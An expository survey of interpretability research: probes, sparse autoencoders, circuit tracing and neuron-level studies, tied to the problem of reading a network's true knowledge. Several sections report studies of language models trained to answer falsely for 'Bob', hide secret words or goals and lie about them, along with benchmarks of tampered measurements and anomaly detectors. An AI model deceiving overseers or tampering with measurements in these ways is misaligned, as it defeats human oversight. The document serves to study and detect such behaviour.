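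### Good predictions without Newton's laws

A network can predict accurately without having the concepts a scientist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

The simulation used Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They then ran a program that searches for formulas on the predicted forces, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend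 on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Their general test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network learns, without reading its activations. They invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state, fine-tune the network on a few examples of each, and check its answers on other inputs. If the network learns in terms of the true state, its answers should agree for inputs that share a state and usually differ for inputs that don't.

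For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true boards, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to play legally.

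These results are compatible with the successful probes and interventions. A network can use the board to predict moves, while fine-tuning builds on something else, such as the list of legal moves. Christiano's map has to translate the model the network already has, so the probes and interventions are more relevant to it than the fine-tuning results are. How a network was trained also matters. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study, led by Vafa, of the Othello network trained on championship games. That network could treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another, even when both led to the same board. A map from its activations to boards would have to work despite that inconsistency.

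In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially unrelated to the lists for neighboring bins. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, a network can't compute distances accurately, so it can't compute the force.

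Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Past positions available | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network represented Newton's force almost exactly. Given 100, it predicted more accurately and represented the dimensions and orientation of an ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. A researcher who probed this second network only for force would get a respectable score of 0.9 and miss what it represented best.

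So a network that lacks one human concept may have another that is just as understandable. This evidence is weaker than that for the Othello board because it comes from probes alone, without interventions. It also comes from new networks, so it doesn't establish what the original orbit predictor had learned.

### Language models that answer falsely for Bob

Othello-GPT wasn't trained to output anything that conflicted with its board, so it doesn't test the hacked camera problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately created such a conflict in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did.

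Bob's mistake in addition was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. Given "34 + 52 = 96", the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Other mistakes imitated plausible human errors, such as assuming that a region's largest city is its capital.

Mallen and colleagues trained their probes only on Alice's questions. On those questions, a probe could score well by tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, just as the intended map and the observation-based map both fit accurate footage. They then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output differed.

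They scored each probe by how much of the gap between false and true answers it closed:

Share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's false answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method used two sets of activations for each question, one with "true" added as the answer and one with "false". When trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling.

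In the most demanding test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This corresponds to the situation of a developer who can label only simple cases. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. The same method recovered 92 per cent for both the sentiment of reviews and the hemisphere a city is in, but 49 per cent for subtraction and 40 per cent for science questions.

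The activations still contained most of the information the probes missed. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts, using the correct answers as labels, it recovered 98 per cent of the gap. The difficulty was finding such an accurate probe using only the labels a developer would have.

The results also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while some on later layers followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule requires labels only for trusted questions. It resembles the proposal to make the vault's reporters read early activations, and the counterexample to that proposal was not typical of these models.

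### Detecting that something is unusual

Mallen and colleagues also tested a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach ARC had proposed for the vault. Their detector learned the normal pattern of probe scores from Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

A later test showed that this figure was too optimistic. Every normal prompt had contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for mistakes. They trained the detectors on four names from the first group and tested them on other names from both groups. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection got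 no easier for any set of questions except modular addition, and it often got much harder.

No detector worked well across all models and subjects. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It was allowed to study unlabeled examples from the test itself, which a developer trying to catch the first dangerous case would not have. On Llama, average scores for subjects other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

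Johnston and colleagues knew exactly what they had planted, yet the first version of the test still contained a clue they hadn't intended. A developer looking for unknown changes in a working system has no equivalent way to discover that a detector has learned the wrong clue.

### A diamond in a Python list

The quirky models give false answers, but those experiments include no falsified evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the hacked-camera scenario with a small programmed version of the diamond vault. Each example is a piece of Python code in which a "vault" is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each perform several operations. Three measurements then check whether the list contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether the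 word "Diamond" appears when it is printed.

In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's functions so that the other two measurements always come out positive. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and the task is to distinguish fake positives from real ones.

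They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, much as the vault's predictor predicts camera footage. The training data contained 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted examples, of which 10 per cent were fake positives. The methods being tested never received the true labels for the untrusted examples.

One method uses failed attempts to tamper with measurements. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably interfered with them. Researchers can therefore train a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then use it on cases where all the measurements are positive. This requires several sensors and some failed attempts at tampering, so it would not help a person who has only a single, perfectly forged video.

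Roger and colleagues built three more sets of examples, with mixed results:

| Examples | Fact to recover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether it really makes the money | The probe for inconsistent measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Whether the original text met a condition | The same probe beat the baselines, but fell short of one trained on true labels |
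| Computer programs | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | No method beat the baselines |

For the vault, the paper's summary describes the best methods as nearly matching a probe trained on the true labels, but its detailed results show a substantial gap. The failure on computer programs is also hard to interpret, because the language model predicted the test results poorly and may not have computed whether the programs were correct. In the stories, the "truth" was GPT-4's judgment of what would happen.

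None of the examples came from an AI that was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand or had a language model generate it, and they left resistance to deliberate evasion for future work. The results show that some methods can recover a fact despite false measurements, but not that they would still work if training rewarded an AI for defeating them.

### Models with secrets

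Experimenters who train a probe for Bob's mistakes have already chosen what to look for, but an investigator may not know what to ask. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies this situation with three kinds of model. One has a secret word, such as "gold", another follows a hidden instruction encoded in its prompt, and the third has secret knowledge of the user's gender. The experimenters trained all three to conceal the secret when asked about it directly.

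To find the secret word, an investigator needs a method that produces guesses, either by getting the model to write text that indirectly reveals the word or by searching its activations. Fitting a probe to labeled examples won't work, because labeling them requires already knowing the word. The experimenters can check the investigator's guess against the word they planted.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) examines models that hide a goal. In one condition, a model pursued the goal and lied about it. The experimenters added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and used a probe on the activations to distinguish these lies from honest denials of other goals. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.997.

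In a second condition, which serves as a control, the model had no hidden goal, but the same comparison still gave an AUROC of 0.745. If the denials in this condition were honest, a probe that responded only to lying should have scored about 0.5. The near-perfect score shows that the probe can find lies in these models, but the control result suggests that it also responds to something else, perhaps the subject of the goal.

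### Facts that nobody planted

The experiments differ in what researchers trained into the networks, so they provide different evidence about concepts that a network forms by itself. In the secret-word models, training supplied the secret. In the quirky models, fine-tuning supplied only the false answers, and the ability to recognize a correct answer came mostly from earlier training on ordinary text. The Othello network formed a representation of the board without being taught one, because this helped it predict moves. It is therefore the best of these examples of a concept that arose unaided.

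Planted behavior may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of a network. Mallen and colleagues made most of their quirky models with LoRA, a method that adds a small adjustment to the existing weights. A model trained this way can learn to switch its final answer for Bob without changing how it works out the correct one. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery in the hardest test fell from 76 to 69 per cent, averaged over every model except the largest. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions reduced average recovery across all methods from 63 to 41 per cent. The recovery figure for any one planted behavior therefore can't be used as an estimate for lies or mistakes that develop during ordinary training.

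Experimenters can reduce this artificiality by studying concealment they didn't create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests truthfulness probes on the activations of Chinese language models, including two versions of Qwen3. The experimenters still need an independent source for the facts, so they can include only questions that people can already answer.

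If a method fails to find a planted fact that the model does represent, it is unlikely to be dependable on harder ones. A success is weaker evidence, because the experimenters usually knew which concept to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work on orbits, where they could probe for forces and ellipses because physicists had already described both. In Othello, researchers could use the true boards to confirm that "mine" and "yours" were the right terms, but someone had to think of those terms first.

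## Searches for single concepts in trained networks

For a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, researchers have far more candidate concepts to consider than they do for Othello, and nothing as well defined to check them against. Many therefore start with a single unit of the network, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and ask whether one human concept describes them all. If this works for most units, much of Christiano's map could be a list of units and the concepts they match.

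### A unit for cats

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a Google network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network only had to reconstruct each frame from its inner activations, under a penalty that favored having few of them active. It became famous in 2012 for a unit that responded to cats.

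Le and colleagues studied the network's face unit most closely. They tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent correctly, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent. In the cat test, which had the same proportion of positive images, the best neuron scored about 75 per cent.

Part of the gain came from picking the best of many candidates. The best of 100,000 simple filters, sampled from the training images, scored 74 per cent on faces without a deep network. In a more convincing control, Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a standard detector found a face and trained the network again. The best neuron then scored only 72.5 per cent, so the original unit's accuracy depended on the faces in the videos. They did not change the unit's activation to see what depended on it,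 so their evidence is the same kind that a probe provides.

### Neurons with several meanings

Most neurons in later networks seemed to match single concepts less closely. The best-known example, which Anthropic (2023) used to explain the problem, is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one language-model neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

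The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to squeeze a long list of concepts f into a shorter list of activations x and then recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the model as

x = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where W holds one direction per concept, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between f and f′, weighted by each concept's importance.

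*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which three concepts share two neurons. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: "cat" at (1, 0), "car" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" at (−0.5, −0.87), with b set to zero. An image with only a cat gives the activations (1, 0). The scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. An image with a cat and a car gives the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the scores after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network still detects both, but at half strength. If cats and cars rarely appear together, this interference causes little error, and the network can represent a third concept. Neither neuron represents a single concept. The first, for example, has a value of 1 for cats and −0.5 for cars and trees.

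A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron then responds to both concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this case and two others, in which the network stores concepts non-linearly or builds its representation without separate concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore measures superposition by how many concepts one can read back per dimension, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

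### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store concepts in superposition, naming its neurons won't produce a map, and researchers first have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by rewriting a list of activations x as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then trying to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),  x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each entry of f belongs to one item in a learned dictionary, and each column of W_dec is that item's direction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

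L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many items or using them strongly. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making the directions longer and the entries smaller.

In a small example, the two activations are (3, 4), and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). b is zero and λ is 0.1.

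| Items used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

One active item adds less to the loss than two, so training favors the third item, though its activation settles slightly below the true strength. The loss does not measure how the network uses these activations. Suppose the network computes "furry" along the first direction and "whiskers" along the second, and the two nearly always occur together. Training the sparse autoencoder would still favor a single "cat" item, even if no later part of the network combined them.

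### What the dictionaries contain

Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 items, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic called the next main obstacle "engineering rather than science". Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a version of the model Claude that Anthropic released in 2024, in which it held the item for the Golden Gate Bridge at an artificially high level. The model brought up the bridge constantly, so the item's direction affected the output.

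However, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends partly on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but with different starting weights, shared only about 30 per cent of their items. If the items were simply the network's own concepts, the dictionaries should have overlapped much more.

Dictionaries also divide concepts awkwardly. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one item for "cat" with many narrower ones, such as items for cats in poems and cats in veterinary advice. In absorption, a general item is inactive where a specific item already represents the general concept. An "animal" item might be active for dogs and horses but not for cats, because the "cat" item's direction already includes the animal part and training penalizes using both. Someone using the "animal" item to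 detect animals would then miss cats.

Searches for concepts produce plausible results in untrained networks too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation of a network against explicit alternatives.

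Sparse autoencoders also lose some information. Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that if you replace a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. This tended to be hard to see in papers, because they reported the prediction error (the loss) on a linear scale, which makes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 look no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

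The most practical objection is that simpler methods often do better. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on dictionary items with ordinary probes in cases where the items should have helped, such as when labels were few or often wrong. The dictionary probes sometimes did better on a single dataset but had no consistent advantage across datasets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and another from 2025 to support its statement that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

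### Replies to the criticism

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. An untrained network may yield sensible items because its input already has the right structure. Text consists of many things that each occur rarely, and random weights largely preserve that pattern, so an item for the word "cat" may reflect the word in the prompt rather than anything the network has computed. Some items in trained networks clearly depend on learned computation, but the usual summary scores rate these items and those that only reflect the input highly.

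Some dictionary items that looked like errors from training have turned out to reflect the network itself. These items are active on a large share of all text, which worried researchers because a sparse dictionary shouldn't contain any like that. When the researchers deleted the part of the activations that these items described and trained a new sparse autoencoder on the rest, far fewer such items appeared.

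Leo Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq about lost performance but also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each item is active. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on "mine" and "yours", also accepted the point, but he thought that the conversion into computing power was hard to get right and that the tool could be useful despite its errors.

Losing to probes matters less when the purpose is to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that coming up with one will often be the hardest part. This argument is fair for someone exploring an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't help a developer who already knows the question, such as whether there is a cat in the room, and wants the most accurate answer.

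All of this assumes that concepts add up linearly in the activations. A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes this from the assumption that each concept is a single direction. Most current work can adapt with little change if some concepts need several dimensions, but according to the note, researchers would have to start over if concepts don't add linearly.

### From Dallas to Austin

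A dictionary lists items but doesn't show how the network uses one to compute another. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to show those steps. In a transformer, a running total of activations, called the residual stream, passes from layer to layer. Attention blocks copy information into it from earlier words. MLP blocks compute a longer list of hidden activations from the total and add a weighted combination of them back to it.

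Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt in these steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream at each layer and uses a few active items to predict what the MLPs at that layer and later ones will add.
2. Run the prompt with these items in place of the MLP neurons. Keep the original attention patterns fixed, and add error terms that make up the difference from the original activations.
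3. Work out how much each active item contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. An item active at 4 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Delete the items and connections that matter least to the output. This usually removes about nine in ten items and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior.
5. Group similar items by hand and label the groups.
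6. Change those groups in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, with a dictionary of 30 million items. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, items for Dallas activated items for Texas. Items for "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital, and that group and the Texas items together promoted "Austin". The Dallas items also connected directly to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

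Interventions supported the main route. Suppressing the Dallas items weakened the Texas items but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas items with California items from a version of the prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

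The control tests showed that swaps can succeed through directions the network doesn't normally use, but that explanation is less plausible for a set of different interventions with different predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels before measuring the results. They rely mostly on changes in the model's answer, because their technique holds some earlier activations constant, which guarantees part of the agreement among items.

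This is strong evidence that a match exists for one fact, but it is much harder to say how typical that fact is. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Without error terms, the largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model produced the same next word as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Error terms make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret them, and a graph with the right output may still use a different mechanism from the model's.

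### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

By 2026 several groups were asking whether the dictionaries had been necessary. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The parents", where the verb should be "are", and "The parent", where it should be "is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb, m, and scored a circuit C by

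Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average activation. For m(C), only the units outside the circuit are fixed. If the preference for "are" is 5 points in the whole model, 4.5 in the circuit alone and 0 in the averaged model, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the units in the circuit and leaving the rest running. If the circuit is complete, this should leave almost no preference.

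A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. These circuits were as compact as those built from sparse-autoencoder items. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they measured an MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. Measuring the hidden activations before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with the sparse-autoencoder circuits.

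Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

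The labels are less exact than they appear in the diagram. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up, automates the grouping and description that people had done by hand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

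### Does each neuron have one job?

A neuron that helps to choose verbs in a small circuit may do something unrelated elsewhere, so finding the circuit doesn't show that its neurons have one meaning each. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed that most neurons do. Cammarata had helped to publish some of the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. From preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

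The essay explains the untidy cases as neurons that first detected one concept and then came to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The inputs would look unrelated to someone who saw only the end result. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

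*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tests the idea more formally. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, which restored 73 per cent of the recoverable performance. These tests are much stricter than asking whether a label looks sensible, because a vague or wrong description would fail them. However, they apply mainly to strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

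Ignoring the weak activations is risky. When Anthropic changed its neurons' activation function to discourage superposition, the share of neurons that people could readily explain rose from 35 to 60 per cent, according to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. But Anthropic later suspected that some superposition had survived in the smaller activations. Tigges and colleagues did check how much the weak activations matter, and found that deleting the weakest 92.2 per cent in the parts of the model they studied raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent.

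inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied that same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number it had to keep for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear label, a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow. This result doesn't contradict the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

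An Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

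A neuron that adds "John" helps to produce a word. A neuron that adds "cat" would likewise have one clear job, but that job might be to prepare the answer "cat", whether or not there was a cat in the room. A readable unit is therefore only a candidate for the intended map. It is also not always the best detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons picked out harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

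### What is left of superposition

The new findings are hard to reconcile with heavy superposition among neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) predicts that a network relying heavily on superposition will have few concepts located in one neuron or even a few. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for the older image networks. In the most famous example, a car detector seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could reassemble it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

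Linda Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry the results of every layer in a limited number of dimensions. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the MLP neurons, where there is less need to compress and interference everywhere would create too much noise. This would explain why neurons can be readable while the residual stream is not.

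Not all of Anthropic's researchers agree with this picture. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic. It also explains why a perfect dictionary wouldn't be enough. All the dictionary's items interact through the same narrow residual stream, so two items that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. A reader who took that weight literally would infer a causal link that plays no useful part in the model's behavior.

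### Is the concept absent, or did the search miss it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found items for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. When they suppressed the item for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They found such items in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or the dictionary may have had no item for the word it planned.

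Researchers can test whether a search failed because of its method by keeping the network fixed and changing the method. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama. They measured neurons at a different point and got circuits a hundredth of the size, so the earlier failure had come from the measurement. For the poems, researchers could train a probe at the line break to predict the rhyme word. If the probe worked on poems where the dictionary showed no plan, and changing the probe's direction in the network changed the rhyme, then the network had planned the rhyme and the dictionary had missed it.

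The opposite test keeps the method fixed and changes the network. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image network, at the same size and on the same data but with a modern architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easily interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Here the network itself had changed, although Cammarata thinks weak tools had also made the original look less interpretable than it was. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent in language models is harder to explain, because both the models and the tools differed.

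A search can also fail because it never used the right inputs. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that finds neurons in GPT-2 Small from the weights and a single sample text, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. It can find neurons that were never active on that text, which a search through recorded activations would miss. When an attribution graph has large error terms, the missing concept may be in the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

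Evidence that a concept is absent has to come from the network's behavior. If the network fails at tasks that need the concept, and a probe trained with correct labels also fails, the concept's absence becomes the better explanation. The case for absence is stronger still if something else explains the network's success, as the shape of the ellipse did for the orbit predictor that saw 100 past positions.

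A failed search is stronger evidence that a concept is absent if the method usually finds concepts that are present. Experimenters can estimate how often it does by planting concepts in a network and searching for them. Suppose a concept has a 50 per cent chance of being present, and the method never reports one that isn't. If the method finds a quarter of the concepts that are present, a failed search lowers the probability only to about 43 per cent. If it finds 95 per cent of them, the probability falls to about 5 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their own method was closer to the weaker of these two cases, and wrote that finding nothing dangerous in a model would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

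## Searches for whole statements such as "a cat is in the room"

Finding a direction for "cat" doesn't tell anyone whether there is a cat in the room. "Cat" is a concept, while "the cat is in the room" is a statement, which can be true or false. A language model that reads any of these four sentences would probably activate the same items for "cat" and "room", but the sentences make different claims:

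| Sentence | What it claims about the room |
|---|---|
| The cat is in the room. | The cat is there |
| The dog is in the room, and the cat is in the garden. | The dog is there, and the cat isn't |
| The cat is not in the room. | The cat isn't there |
| Imagine that the cat is in the room. | Nothing |

To tell these apart, researchers need to find out how the network ties an object to a place, and how it marks a statement as denied or imagined. They also need to know whether the network treats the statement as true. A network given a liar's claim about the cat has to represent the claim to respond to it, but may treat it as false.

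### Propositions and attitudes

Philosophers call the content of a statement a proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to recover an AI system's propositions and attitudes as well as its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents an earthquake, researchers also need to know whether it is predicting the earthquake or trying to cause it.

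Chalmers's central challenge is "thought logging", building a tool that takes a full description of a network's computation and lists the network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes. Christiano needs less, since his map only has to answer the questions people ask.

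The program comes from a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows a human brain that completely, but researchers can inspect all of a network's weights and activations. To interpret them, Chalmers draws on two ideas from theories of mental content, that what a state represents depends partly on what it correlates with and partly on what it causes. Researchers can test for the correlations with probes and for the effects with interventions.

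Chalmers finds that current tools recover concepts better than propositions. Probes need labels for each proposition. A sparse autoencoder can't have a separate dictionary item for every proposition, so researchers would have to work out how its items combine. Some items may not represent anything in the world. For example, an item for sycophancy may be active when a model flatters its user, which a model can do without having a concept of flattery.

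One objection is that only minds have beliefs. Chalmers replies that a thermostat in some sense represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and that researchers can study such states without deciding whether the system has a mind.

A match between activations and the world also may not show that the model represents the world. In language models, for example, the activations for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such a match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as how people use the words. On the account he examines, the model represents colors only if its use of the match explains its success at some task. He also notes that people often talk about things that are absent, false or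 fictional. In a model that reads only text, an activation that tracks the word "cat" may therefore not reliably indicate where cats are.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating something inside a language model as a belief:

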